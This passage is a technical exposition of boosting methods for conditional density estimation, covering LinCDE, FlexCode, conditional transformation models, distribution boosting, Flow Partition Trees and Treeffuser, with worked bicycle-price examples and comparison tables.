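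### Tilting a density

Gao and Hastie (2021), in *LinCDE*, start from a fixed base density κ(y), such as a normal density, and multiply it by a factor that depends on the features:

$$f(y\mid x)=\kappa(y)\,\exp\!\big(z(y)^{\top}\beta(x)-\psi(\beta(x))\big).$$

Here z(y) is a list of k fixed functions of the outcome, and β(x) holds their weights, which the trees learn. ψ makes the total area under the density equal 1, and the exponential keeps the density positive. With a normal base and z(y) = (y, y²), the family contains only normal distributions. By default, LinCDE instead uses ten splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces. They let the logarithm of the density bend in several places, so the density can be skewed or have two peaks.

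Each boosting round adds a tree's output γ(x) to the weights. This multiplies the current density by $e^{z(y)^\top\gamma(x)}$ and rescales it, a change that Gao and Hastie call tilting.

Suppose the outcome has only three price ranges, and the current forecast gives them probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for every bicycle in a leaf. The leaf contains ten past sales, with five in the first range, two in the second and three in the third. Let u be −1, 0 and 1 for the three ranges, and let z = (u, u²). The weights that best fit the ten sales are γ = (−0.255, 0.949).

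| Price range | Current probability | Factor | Product | After a full step | After a tenth of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 50 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 50 to 70 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 70 to 90 | 0.3 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Dividing each product by their total, 2.0, gives the new probabilities. The full step reproduces the shares in the leaf exactly, because two functions are enough to describe any change to three probabilities. With u alone, the tilt could only match the average of u in the leaf, −0.2, and would give 0.41, 0.39 and 0.21, without the dip in the middle. LinCDE has ten functions for 40 bins, so its fit follows the main shape of the outcomes but not every bump in a histogram.

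All bicycles in a leaf get the same factors, but their new probabilities can differ. If earlier trees gave another bicycle 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the products would be 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2. Their total is 2.5, so the full step would give 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08.

### Fitting the curve with counts

To find the best weights by maximum likelihood, one needs the area under $\kappa(y)e^{z(y)^\top\beta}$, which generally has no formula. Lindsey's method, from 1974, avoids this integral by turning the problem into a regression on counts:

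1. Divide the range of the outcome into B bins of equal width, with midpoints $y_b$.
2. Count the observations $n_b$ in each bin.
3. Fit a Poisson regression, the standard model for counts, in which the expected count $\mu_b$ satisfies

$$\log\mu_b=\beta_0+\log\kappa(y_b)+z(y_b)^{\top}\beta.$$

The method works because the log-likelihood of these counts, $\sum_b(n_b\log\mu_b-\mu_b)$, is the original problem with a sum over bins in place of the integral. The intercept $\beta_0$ normalizes the density by making the expected counts add up to the number of observations. More bins bring the sum closer to the integral but take more computing time.

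Gao and Hastie also penalize the squared third derivative of $z(y)^\top\beta$. The penalty is zero when this function is a parabola, so with a normal base density, a strong penalty pulls the forecast towards a normal distribution instead of a flat one.

Boosting complicates the fit because the cases in a leaf already have different densities, and a single intercept can't normalize them all. LinCDE therefore fits the Poisson regression to the leaf's average bin probabilities, rescales each case's density separately, and repeats both steps until the weights stop changing. Gao and Hastie prove that this reaches the maximum likelihood solution when there is no penalty and every outcome lies at a bin midpoint.

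### Choosing the splits

A tree should split the cases where doing so raises the likelihood most. Computing this exactly would take two Lindsey fits for every candidate split. LinCDE uses an approximation that needs only one fit for the whole region. For a single tree, the gain per case is about

$$\frac{n_L n_R}{2n^2}\,(\bar z_L-\bar z_R)^{\top}V^{-1}(\bar z_L-\bar z_R),$$

where $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of cases on the two sides and $\bar z_L$ and $\bar z_R$ are the averages of z(y) there. V is the covariance matrix of z(y) under the current fit, plus a term for the penalty. In later rounds, the averages are of z(y) minus its expected value under each case's current forecast.

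With z(y) = y, this is the usual rule for regression trees, which compares only means. With more functions in z, a split can also improve the fit when the means are equal. Suppose bicycles of one make sell for 40 or 60 dollars and those of another make for 20 or 80, with each price equally likely. Both makes average 50, so separating them does not reduce squared error. The average squared price is 2,600 for the first make and 3,400 for the second, and LinCDE can use this difference.

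Gao and Hastie checked this with simulated distributions that differed in variance, number of peaks or skewness. Two of ten features determined the distribution, and these two accounted for over 99% of the importance in single trees. In another simulation, boosted estimates varied about half as much between samples as estimates from a single tree.

### Outcomes that need preparation

Equal-width bins work badly when the outcome has a long tail, because a few extreme values stretch the range and leave most bins nearly empty. Gao and Hastie recommend modelling a transformed outcome, such as its logarithm, then converting the density back.

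Another problem arises when the distributions for different cases lie far apart, because ten splines have to cover the whole range and each case's density gets only a few of them. In one simulation, every distribution had two peaks one unit apart, but its centre varied between −3 and 3 depending on one feature. LinCDE missed the two peaks, but recovered them after the researchers subtracted each case's true mean and modelled what remained. In practice, another model has to estimate the means, and its errors blur the peaks.

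### LinCDE's tests

Gao and Hastie compared LinCDE with quantile regression forests and with distribution boosting, Friedman's method of transforming the outcome in steps. In two simulations with 1,000 training cases and 20 features, LinCDE had the best log score. Its improvement over a normal distribution that ignores the features was 60% to 80% of the improvement the true density would achieve.

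In the first simulation, two features determined the mean and variance of a normal distribution. LinCDE attributed about 87% of the importance to these features, compared with 40% for the forest. LinCDE's 90% intervals covered 91.9% of outcomes with an average width of 1.84, while the forest's covered 93.3% with a width of 2.02. In the second simulation, one feature determined whether the distribution had one peak or two. The forest's intervals were slightly narrower (1.76 versus 1.78), and the two methods had almost the same pinball loss.

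In that simulation, LinCDE's curves had unnecessary bends where the true density was a simple bell and were too flat where it had two peaks, because the penalty has the same strength for every case.

The real-data tests were on small datasets. The table shows the average log scores on held-out cases, over 20 random splits.

| Outcome | Cases | LinCDE | Distribution boosting | Quantile regression forest |
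|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of geyser eruptions | 299 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| Height, ages 14 to 40 | 1,956 | 3.19 | 3.29 | 3.30 |
| Height, ages 14 to 17 | 542 | 3.61 | 4.21 | 3.93 |
| Change in bone density | 485 | −1.89 | −1.49 | −1.67 |

LinCDE had the best log score on all four, but that score favours it because the other two methods predict quantiles, which Gao and Hastie converted to densities by dividing the outcome into bins. The pinball loss needs no such conversion, and the differences on it were much smaller. At the median, LinCDE and distribution boosting both scored 0.37 on the geyser data, and the forest was slightly ahead of LinCDE on the larger height dataset, with 2.19 against 2.20. Distribution boosting did clearly worse than LinCDE only on the teenagers' heights, with 4.90 against 3.79.

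A density of free shape can reveal a change in the number of peaks, as it does in the geyser data. After a wait of more than 70 minutes, eruptions at Old Faithful tend to be either short or long, while after a shorter wait their lengths have a single peak. LinCDE's forecasts had two peaks for a wait of 85 minutes and one for 60 minutes, although this pattern was not built into the model.

On a personal computer, 100 trees took about 5 seconds with 1,000 cases, compared with 1.3 seconds for the forest and 13 for distribution boosting.

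### Building the density from waves

FlexCode requires no new kind of tree, because it turns density estimation into a series of ordinary regressions. Izbicki and Lee (2017), in *Converting High-Dimensional Regression to High-Dimensional Conditional Density Estimation*, scale the outcome to lie between 0 and 1 and write its density as a weighted sum of fixed functions:

$$f(y\mid x)=\sum_j\beta_j(x)\,\phi_j(y).$$

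A common choice is the Fourier basis, which consists of the constant 1 and the waves $\sqrt2\cos(2\pi jy)$ and $\sqrt2\sin(2\pi jy)$ for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These functions are orthonormal, meaning that the integral of the product of two different ones is 0 and the integral of each one squared is 1. Multiplying both sides by $\phi_j(y)$ and integrating therefore removes every term but one:

$$\beta_j(x)=\int\phi_j(y)\,f(y\mid x)\,dy=\mathbb E\big[\phi_j(Y)\mid x\big].$$

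Each weight is a conditional mean, so squared-error boosting can estimate it. For each $j$, the forecaster replaces every past outcome $y_i$ with $\phi_j(y_i)$ and boosts a model for this new outcome.

Take the five-year-old bicycles that sell for 40 or 60 dollars with equal probability, and scale prices from 0 to 100 dollars. The average of $\sqrt2\cos(2\pi Y)$ is −1.14 and the averages of the sine waves are all zero. If boosting estimated every average exactly, the densities per dollar would be:

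| Frequencies used | At 10 dollars | At 20 dollars | At 40 dollars | At 50 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| Four | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

The curve is symmetric around 50. With two frequencies, it has a single peak in the middle, where no bicycle sells. With four, it peaks close to 40 and 60 but also has a false bump near 10 and is negative at 20. Negative values and false bumps are typical when a limited number of waves represents a density that is flat in some places and steep in others.

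Izbicki and Lee (2016), in *Nonparametric Conditional Density Estimation in a High-Dimensional Regression Setting*, describe the repair that FlexCode uses. FlexCode first sets negative values to zero. If the remaining area is below 1, it scales the curve up. If the area is above 1, it lowers the whole curve by a constant and sets the new negative values to zero, choosing the constant so that the final area is 1. In the example with four frequencies, the area is about 1.28 after the first step, and the curve has to come down by about 0.0045. The bumps near 10 and 90 dollars still hold about 3% of the probability each after this repair. FlexCode removes any bump whose probability is below a limit δ. A limit of 5% would remove both, but it would also remove a real group of bicycles that made up 4% of sales.

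### A squared-error loss for densities

FlexCode chooses the number of functions and the limit δ with a loss that measures the squared distance between the estimated and true densities:

$$L(\hat f,f)=\iint\big(\hat f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x)\big)^2\,dy\,dP(x),$$

where P is the distribution of the features. The true density is unknown, but expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on the true density alone, and this term is the same for every forecast. Held-out data can estimate the rest:

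$$\hat L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\int\hat f(y\mid x_i)^2\,dy-2\,\hat f(y_i\mid x_i)\Big].$$

The part in brackets is a strictly proper scoring rule. Its second term rewards a high density at the outcome, and its first term stops forecasters from improving their score by exaggerating their peaks. For the first bicycle's price distribution in the introduction, the integral is 0.017. The score is −0.033 if the bicycle sells for 55 dollars and 0.007 if it sells for 90. If it sells for 110, where the density is zero, the score is 0.017, whereas the log score would be infinite.

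This tolerance suits FlexCode, whose repaired densities contain zeros, but the loss therefore penalizes a forecast only slightly for giving zero density to an outcome that occurs. The loss values also depend on the unit of the outcome, and cases with narrow, tall densities count most.

For a sum of J orthonormal functions, the loss for one case splits into two parts before any repair:

$$\int(\hat f-f)^2\,dy=\sum_{j\le J}(\hat\beta_j-\beta_j)^2+\sum_{j>J}\beta_j^2.$$

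The first part is the error of the regressions, and the second comes from the functions left out. Adding functions reduces the second part but adds estimation error to the first. Since the first part is a sum of squared errors, improving any one regression improves the density estimate.

In their 2017 article, Izbicki and Lee tested regression methods other than boosting, and the best choice depended on the data. When only one feature mattered, a method that selects features had the same loss with about 1,000 features as with a few. This result supports the general approach, but the accuracy of a boosted version still depends on how well boosting predicts the waves.

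In *Conditional Density Estimation Tools in Python and R*, Dalmasso, Pospisil and colleagues (2019) describe FlexZBoost, a version of FlexCode that uses XGBoost and that astronomers use to estimate the distances of galaxies. They estimate that FlexCode can handle about a million training cases on an ordinary computer. A forecast takes little space to store because the weights define the whole curve, and 35 weights were enough in one application. *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches* (2020) adds a step that sharpens the density by raising it to a power α, and notes that random forests generally work better than XGBoost on smaller datasets.

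### Adding up effects on a transformed CDF

Conditional transformation models describe the CDF instead of the density. Hothorn and colleagues write it as

$$F(v\mid x)=\Phi\big(h(v\mid x)\big),\qquad h(v\mid x)=\sum_j h_j(v\mid x_j),$$

where Φ is the standard normal CDF and v is a threshold for the outcome. Each $h_j$ depends on the threshold and usually on one feature. Other distribution functions can take the place of Φ.

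If h is a straight line in v, the forecast is a normal distribution. For example, h = 0.1(v − 50) gives a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If another feature adds −1, the sum becomes 0.1(v − 60), which moves the mean to 60. If it adds −0.05(v − 50) instead, the sum is 0.05(v − 50), and the standard deviation doubles to 20. A curved $h_j$ can change the skew or the number of peaks. In older transformation models, the features could only add a constant, which shifts the transformed outcome but doesn't change its spread.

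As in the 2002 algorithm, the training data have one yes-or-no label for each pair of case and grid threshold. The loss at each threshold can be the logistic loss or the squared error. As in gamboostLSS, each round adds a small fraction of the base learner that best fits the gradients. Each base learner is a smooth function of the threshold and usually one feature, fitted to all pairs of case and threshold.

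These surfaces change gradually from one threshold to the next, so they avoid the erratic jumps between neighbouring bins that arise when each threshold has its own leaf value, as in the 2002 algorithm. But nothing ensures that h increases with v, and the density is negative wherever h falls. Hothorn and colleagues found negative densities mainly in models that fit badly, and they treat them as a warning to simplify the model. None occurred in their own studies once they had chosen a suitable number of rounds. They also describe ways to prevent negative densities, such as accepting only updates that keep h increasing.

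They prove that, for the squared-error loss with the identity function in place of Φ, the estimates approach the true CDF as data accumulate, even if the number of features grows too. The proof requires that only a limited number of features matter and that their effects add up as the model assumes.

A simulation compared the transformation model with boosted normal distributions and with a kernel estimator, which averages the outcomes of similar cases. It used 200 cases, and two features determined the mean and variance of a normally distributed outcome. The transformation model and the boosted normal distributions were about equally accurate, with a typical error in the estimated probabilities of just under 0.02. The transformation model had smaller worst-case errors, and the kernel estimator had the largest typical error. But the simulation suited the transformation model, because the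 true effects added up on exactly the scale that it assumes.

One application used data on 24,166 children in India. The model estimated the distribution of height for age, relative to a reference population, in each of 412 districts, with similar curves for neighbouring districts. In the states of Meghalaya and Assam, the 0.1 quantile was low and the 0.9 quantile was high, a sign of severe inequality, while in Uttar Pradesh both quantiles were low.

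### How the three differ

| | LinCDE | FlexCode | Conditional transformation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of smoothness | Splines and a penalty | A limited number of waves | Splines in the outcome and the features |
| Valid density | Always | After repair | Only if the fitted CDF never falls |
| Models to fit | One | One per basis function | One, on all pairs of case and threshold |
| What one can inspect | Importance of each feature | Importance in each regression | A surface for each feature |

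FlexCode's regressions can run in parallel, but 35 regressions produce 35 lists of important features, and a feature's importance for one wave is hard to interpret in terms of the outcome. The transformation model is the easiest to read because each surface shows how one feature changes the whole distribution. However, it leaves out interactions between features unless the forecaster adds a term for them, whereas LinCDE's trees can find interactions automatically.

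None of the three methods learns much about the tails. FlexCode gives no probability to outcomes outside the range it was scaled to, and its waves force the density to be equal at both ends of that range. LinCDE's splines are straight lines beyond their outermost knots, so with a normal base density the tails fall off like a normal distribution's, provided the bins extend far enough to include them. In a transformation model, Φ and the way the splines continue past the last threshold determine the tails.

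Direct comparisons of LinCDE and FlexCode give mixed results. Reisach, Luedtke and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Transforming Conditional Density Estimation Into a Single Nonparametric Regression Task*, using a tree-based regression for FlexCode. The table shows the squared-error density loss, where lower is better. The first three columns come from simulations with 10,000 training cases and 20 features, and the last comes from US survey data on the incomes of 113,104 people.

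| Method | One relevant feature | Two relevant features | All features relevant | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinCDE | −0.336 | −0.396 | −0.283 | −0.030 |
| FlexCode with trees | −0.307 | −0.370 | −0.258 | −0.039 |
| Distributional random forests | −0.345 | −0.397 | −0.282 | −0.032 |

LinCDE did better in the simulations, where every true distribution was normal. Its penalty pulls estimates towards that shape. FlexCode did better on incomes, although its curves for particular groups of people had bumps that Reisach and colleagues attribute to the waves. They kept most settings the same across datasets, so tuning could change the ranking. They also trained the forests on only 50,000 of the income records to limit memory use.

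Reisach and colleagues' own method, condensité, needs only one regression. For each case, it draws 100 random values y′ and computes the height at each y′ of a narrow bell curve centred on the actual outcome. The regression then predicts this height from x and y′. The mean height for a given x and y′ is a slightly blurred version of the density at y′, so removing negative values from the fitted function and rescaling it gives a density estimate. The drawback is that the training table has 100 rows per case.

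On incomes, condensité had the highest loss of the six methods when it used boosted trees (−0.024) and the lowest when it used a neural network instead (−0.041). On satellite images of vegetation, the boosted version had a lower loss than LinCDE on held-out cases from the training region (−0.88 against −0.83), but both methods relied on features that a neural network had extracted from the images.

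## Boosting by transforming the outcome step by step

In each round, the methods so far add a correction to a quantity such as a parameter, a quantile or the logarithm of a density. Another family transforms the outcome variable itself. It starts from a simple distribution and applies small transformations one after another until the transformed values are distributed like the real outcomes. The whole chain defines the forecast distribution, so each transformation can be crude as long as later ones correct the remaining errors.

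### Finding where a forecast is wrong

*Contrast Trees and Distribution Boosting* (Friedman, 2019) starts with a new kind of decision tree, the contrast tree. An ordinary regression tree groups cases with similar outcomes. A contrast tree uses two numbers for each case, the real outcome y and a value z drawn at random from the forecast, and groups the cases so that the distributions of y and z differ as much as possible in some of the groups.

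The discrepancy d of a group is the average gap between the CDF of its y values and the CDF of its z values, with extra weight in the tails. For each candidate split, the algorithm computes

$$f_l\,f_r\,\max(d_l,d_r)^2,$$

where $f_l$ and $f_r$ are the shares of cases on the two sides, and picks the split with the highest value. Only the worse side counts, so the tree isolates badly forecast groups. The product of the shares discourages very small ones.

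With other measures of discrepancy, a contrast tree can check almost any model. Friedman trained a boosted classifier on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, and it was wrong for 13% of the test cases. A contrast tree found that the error rate was 2.7% in one group, which contained 43% of the people, and 41% in another, which contained 5.6%.

The probabilities were worse than the classifications. In a group with 40% of the people, 3.7% earned more than 50,000 dollars, but the average forecast probability was 18%. Boosting with squared error instead of the logistic loss cut the average discrepancy to a third or less, while the classification error barely changed. This matters for the threshold methods because the 2002 algorithm also minimizes a logistic loss. Friedman blames the logistic function for damping extreme probabilities. But the logistic loss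 is proper, so such damping doesn't lower the expected loss, and stopping the boosting too early could have much the same effect.

### Distribution boosting

Distribution boosting uses contrast trees to correct the forecast as well as to check it:

1. For each training case, draw a value z from a starting distribution, such as a normal distribution that is the same for every case.
2. Build a contrast tree to find regions of x where y and z are distributed differently.
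3. In each region, find the transformation that sends every quantile of z to the same quantile of y, which is $g(z)=\hat F_y^{-1}(\hat F_z(z))$.
4. Move each z a fraction α of the way, to $(1-\alpha)z+\alpha\,g(z)$.
5. Build a new tree with the moved values, and continue until the average discrepancy stops falling.

Suppose a region contains five bicycles. Sorting the draws and the prices separately gives the transformation:

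| Draw from the forecast | Observed price of the same rank | Draw after a tenth of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 32.0 |
| 45 | 55 | 46.0 |
| 52 | 60 | 52.8 |
| 60 | 65 | 60.5 |
| 80 | 70 | 79.0 |

The lower draws move up and the highest moves down, so the forecast narrows and its centre rises slightly. A draw and the price in the same row usually belong to different bicycles, because only the two distributions have to match.

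To forecast a new case, one draws many values of z and applies to each the transformations for the regions that contain the case, in the order boosting built the trees. The results are a sample from the forecast distribution. The method makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, and quantiles taken from one sample can't cross. It also works when some outcomes are known only to exceed a limit, because step 3 needs only an estimate of the CDF in each region.

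Friedman tested the method on 25,000 simulated cases with ten features, which affected the location, spread and skew of the outcome in different ways. He started from a standard normal distribution and ran 400 rounds, though the gains were small after about 200. The average distance between a test case's true and estimated CDFs was below 0.035 for half of the cases and below 0.077 for 90%. The estimated quartiles were somewhat more accurate than those from boosting with the pinball loss.

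His second test used real data on how often readers shared about 39,000 online news articles. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of shares. He compared three starting distributions, trained on 20,000 articles and measured the average discrepancy on the rest:

| Starting distribution | Discrepancy before boosting | After boosting |
|---|---|---|
| The same normal distribution for every article | 0.26 | 0.10 |
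| The observed distribution of all articles | 0.24 | 0.092 |
| A boosted median plus a randomly chosen residual | 0.13 | 0.081 |

Even two samples from the same distribution differ by chance. When Friedman repeated the third procedure 50 times with y and z drawn from one distribution, the average discrepancy was 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The third forecast was therefore as close to the data as this check can detect. The other two were less accurate, so it helps to start from a good ordinary model. He also warns that a contrast tree can miss complicated errors, so it can show that a forecast is wrong but not that it is right.

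The method has two drawbacks. Its rounds don't minimize a single loss, so adding a tree can make the fit worse even on the training data. It also produces samples, so estimating a density requires smoothing or binning them.

### Boosting the PIT values

Replacing each outcome with its PIT value, $u=F(y\mid x)$, solves both problems. If the forecast is right, u is uniform for every x. A climatological forecast, which is the same for every case, makes u uniform overall but not for every x. For old bicycles, say, most PIT values might lie below 0.5. A second model can learn this pattern by forecasting the distribution of u from x.

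Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, turned this idea into a boosting method. If the first model has CDF F and density f, and the second has CDF G and density g for u, the combined forecast is

$$F_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=G\big(F(y\mid x)\mid x\big),\qquad f_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=f(y\mid x)\;g\big(F(y\mid x)\mid x\big).$$

The log score of the new forecast is the old score plus $-\log g(u\mid x)$, the second model's own log score. A uniform forecast of u has density 1 and so a log score of 0. The second model therefore improves the forecast on new cases exactly when it predicts u better than a uniform distribution does. Gressmann and colleagues compare this with ordinary boosting, where a model that predicts the residuals better than a constant does improves the sum of the models.

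The rule relies on the log score and fails for other losses, such as the squared-error density loss that FlexCode uses. A boosting round that lowers the log score can therefore make another score worse.

### One round of Flow Partition Trees

The method needs a base learner that can forecast the distribution of u. Angelim (2026), in *Flow Partition Trees*, uses a tree that splits on the outcome as well as on the features. Each leaf is a box, such as old bicycles with u below 0.5. Its density is

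$$\hat c=\frac{\text{share of all cases in the box}}{\text{share of cases in its range of }x\;\times\;\text{its width in }u}.$$

A density of 1 means that the box holds as many cases as a uniform distribution of u would put there.

Suppose half of the bicycles are old and all prices lie between 0 and 100 dollars. Of the old ones, 80% sell for less than 50 dollars, and of the new ones, 20%. One round works as follows:

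1. Transform each price by the current CDF. At the start this is a uniform distribution from 0 to 100, so a price of 40 becomes u = 0.4.
2. Fit the tree to the pairs of x and u. Here it splits by age and at u = 0.5. The box of cheap old bicycles holds 40% of all sales, so its density is 0.4/(0.5 · 0.5) = 1.6. For expensive old bicycles the density is 0.4.
3. If the densities for a given x don't integrate to 1, rescale them. This can happen because the tree may split different parts of the data in a different order.
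4. Shrink the density towards the uniform one, to $(1-\alpha)+\alpha\hat c$. With a learning rate α of 0.5, the two densities for old bicycles become 1.3 and 0.7.
5. Compute the CDF of this density and apply it to u. The old bicycle that sold for 40 moves from 0.4 to 0.52, and a new bicycle with the same price moves from 0.4 to 0.28.

The next tree is fitted to the new values. If it finds the same groups again, the forecast for old bicycles changes like this:

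| Rounds | Probability of a price below 50 | Density below 50, per dollar | Density above 50, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.0130 | 0.0070 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.0145 | 0.0055 |
| 3 | 0.763 | 0.0153 | 0.0048 |

The probability approaches the correct 0.8, and each round closes half of the remaining gap.

Write $\Psi_t$ for the CDF after t rounds and $\tilde f_t$ for the shrunken density from round t. The density after T rounds is the starting density times one factor per round:

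$$\psi_T(y\mid x)=f_0(y)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\tilde f_t\big(\Psi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\big|\,x\big).$$

Each tree estimates the true density divided by the current one, so a factor above 1 raises the forecast where it is too low. For a cheap old bicycle, the first two factors are 1.3 and about 1.12, which gives 0.01 · 1.3 · 1.12 ≈ 0.0145. Gressmann and colleagues use α for the weight of the uniform part, so a large α means a small step.

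The CDF is a chain of increasing, piecewise linear functions. Inverting them one at a time gives any quantile, and the quantiles can't cross. As in the 2002 algorithm, the starting distribution sets hard limits on the range of outcomes. Angelim widens the range of the training outcomes somewhat, but an outcome beyond the widened range gets zero density.

### How much each round must gain

Let $K_t$ be the amount by which the expected log score after t rounds exceeds that of the true distribution. Angelim proves that

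$$K_{t-1}-K_t\;\ge\;\alpha D_t\;\ge\;0,\qquad D_t=\sum_A p_A\log\frac{p_A}{q_A}.$$

The sum runs over the leaves, where $p_A$ is the share of cases in leaf A and $q_A$ is the share that leaf would have if u were uniform for every x. The algorithm chooses its splits to increase this sum, so a better tree guarantees a larger improvement.

In the bicycle example $D_1$ is 0.193, so with α = 0.5 the guaranteed gain is 0.096. The actual gain is 0.8 log 1.3 + 0.2 log 0.7, or 0.139. The bound is lower because it replaces the logarithm of an average of two densities with the average of their logarithms, which is never larger. The uniform density has logarithm 0, so shrinking keeps at least a fraction α of the full step's gain. The rescaling in step 3 can't reduce the expected gain below the bound.

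The proof assumes that the true density and the current forecast lie within the starting range, that the forecast is positive throughout it, and that $K_{t-1}$ is finite. Every leaf must also have positive $p_A$ and $q_A$. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the leaf densities come from the true probabilities. With a finite sample, chance patterns make the estimated $D_t$ positive even when nothing is left to learn, so the theorem doesn't prevent overfitting. Angelim therefore stops when the CRPS on held-out data no longer improves.

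If every tree also captures at least a fixed fraction γ of the remaining excess, so that $D_t\ge\gamma K_{t-1}$, the excess shrinks geometrically:

$$K_T\le(1-\alpha\gamma)^T K_0.$$

With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, less than 5% of the initial error would remain after 100 rounds. The theorem does not show that trees can keep capturing such a fraction, and the last errors may be too complex for a small tree to capture.

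### When outcomes are rounded

The log score can reward spikes when outcomes take only certain values, and each round of boosting can make them taller. Angelim gives an example with no features, in which 80% of the recorded outcomes are 0 and 20% are 1. The starting distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, the learning rate is 1, and no leaf may be narrower than half the range of u.

The first tree splits at 0.5 and gives the two halves densities of 1.6 and 0.4. The average log-likelihood rises by

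$$0.8\log 1.6+0.2\log 0.4\approx 0.193.$$

The CDF always maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so the recorded values don't move. The second tree therefore fits the same pattern and gains another 0.193, as does every later tree. If the outcomes were continuous and spread evenly within each half, the transformed values would be uniform after the first tree, and later trees would gain nothing. The minimum width doesn't prevent the repeated gains, because a leaf that covers half the range of u covers less of the original scale with each tree.

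Meanwhile, the forecast gets worse. After one round, it correctly assigns a probability of 0.8 to the lower half of the range. After five rounds, the average log-likelihood has risen to 0.96, but the forecast assigns the lower half a probability of 0.995, even though a fifth of the outcomes are 1.

The remedy is to treat a recorded value as an interval. If prices are rounded to whole dollars, a recorded price of 60 means the actual price was between 59.50 and 60.50. Training should maximize the probability the model assigns to that interval. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the log-likelihood can't exceed 0.

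Training then passes both ends of each interval through the chain of CDFs. Under the current model, every position within the transformed interval is equally likely, so if the interval runs from 0 to 0.8 and a tree splits at 0.6, three quarters of the case counts towards the left side and one quarter towards the right. This procedure is a version of the expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard way to fit models with partly hidden data. A matching bound holds for the gain in each round.

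In the example, 0 can stand for the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 and 1 for the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The first round again gains 0.193. The intervals then become 0 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1, with 80% and 20% of the cases. When the cases are spread evenly within each interval, they are uniform from 0 to 1, so further rounds gain nothing and boosting stops at the right answer.

The software has to estimate the width of the intervals. It looks for a spacing that fits about 95% of the outcomes, then widens the intervals until at least 95% of the outcomes share an interval with another case's outcome. The intervals can therefore be coarser than the real rounding.

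### What each part contributes

Errors can compound in a chain of CDFs, because each split on the outcome changes the data for all later trees. The full method therefore averages the forecasts of nine chains, each trained on a random 80% of the cases. One chain searches all possible split points on the outcome, while the other eight choose among a few random ones, which makes their errors less alike.

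Angelim removed these parts one at a time on ten datasets. The table shows the median change from the full method with default settings, where positive numbers are worse. Calibration error is the average gap between nominal and observed frequencies at the nine deciles.

| Version | CRPS | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without random split points | +2.4% | +0.051 | −0.001 |
| Without intervals | +1.2% | +0.008 | −0.007 |
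| One chain | +9.9% | +0.537 | +0.009 |
| One chain, without intervals | +11.9% | +0.758 | −0.007 |

After boosting itself, averaging contributes most, especially to the log score, which penalizes a single chain for its occasional very low densities. On the concrete strength data, one boosted chain had a CRPS of 2.70, while a single unboosted tree of the same kind had 4.80, even though only the tree had tuned settings. The single chain did better than the tree on all ten datasets.

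The intervals lowered the CRPS on every dataset but usually increased the calibration error. Part of that increase may come from how calibration is measured. Suppose outcomes are rounded and a forecast spreads its probability evenly over exactly the right interval. The recorded value is the interval's midpoint, so it is never below the forecast's 0.1 to 0.4 quantiles and always below its 0.6 to 0.9 quantiles. Even this ideal forecast therefore has an average gap of at least 0.22.

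On the Abalone data, where the outcome is a whole number of shell rings, the version without intervals had a much better log score (0.92 against 1.97) but a slightly worse CRPS (1.069 against 1.055). This pattern would be expected if the version improved its log score by placing spikes on the whole numbers, so that score is weak evidence of how useful the forecasts are.

Conditional tree flows, which Wang, Awaya and Ma introduced in 2024, build a similar chain differently. As Angelim describes them, each tree splits only the outcome, and a classifier at every split uses the features to predict which side the outcome falls on. At a split of 50 dollars, the classifier might give a ten-year-old bicycle a 0.8 probability of selling for less than that and an eight-year-old one a probability of 0.7, whereas a partition tree gives every bicycle in a box the same density. The method therefore needs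 one classifier per split. Angelim's tests used logistic regression, so they don't show how well the method would do with boosted classifiers.

### Turning noise into outcomes

*Treeffuser* (Beltran-Velez, Grande and colleagues, 2024) also transforms random numbers into outcomes step by step, but its steps are not boosting rounds. It uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It adds more and more random noise to the real outcomes until nothing recognizable is left, and trains one model with ordinary boosting to reverse the process. It then uses this model at every step to turn random numbers into outcomes.

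The training data come from the original table:

1. Take a case with features x and outcome y.
2. Pick a random time t between 0 and 1, which sets the noise level σ(t), and draw a standard normal number ζ.
3. Compute the noisy outcome $y+\sigma(t)\,\zeta$.
4. Add a row with the noisy outcome, t and x as features and −ζ as the target.
5. Repeat this several times for every case, with new noise each time, and boost a model U on all the rows with squared error.

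In symbols, boosting minimizes

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\zeta+U(y+\sigma(t)\zeta,\;t,\;x)\big)^2\Big].$$

The best prediction is minus the average noise, given the noisy outcome. Dividing it by σ(t) gives the slope of the log density of the noisy outcomes, usually called the score function (unrelated to scoring rules):

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\log p_t(y\mid x)=\frac{U(y,t,x)}{\sigma(t)}.$$

This slope points towards values where outcomes are more common. The trees predict the noise instead of the slope because the slope becomes very large at low noise levels, while the noise stays on the same scale at every level. Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that predicting the noise was essential for accuracy and stability.

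The five-year-old bicycles that sell for 40 or 60 dollars with equal probability show how a squared-error model can produce two peaks. Suppose the noisy price is 55:

| Noise level σ | Probability that the real price is 60 | Average real price | Best prediction U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 51.2 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 54.6 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 59.6 | +0.93 |

When there is a lot of noise, a price of 55 is only weak evidence of the real price, so the model moves it towards the middle. When there is little noise, the real price was almost certainly 60, so the model raises the value.

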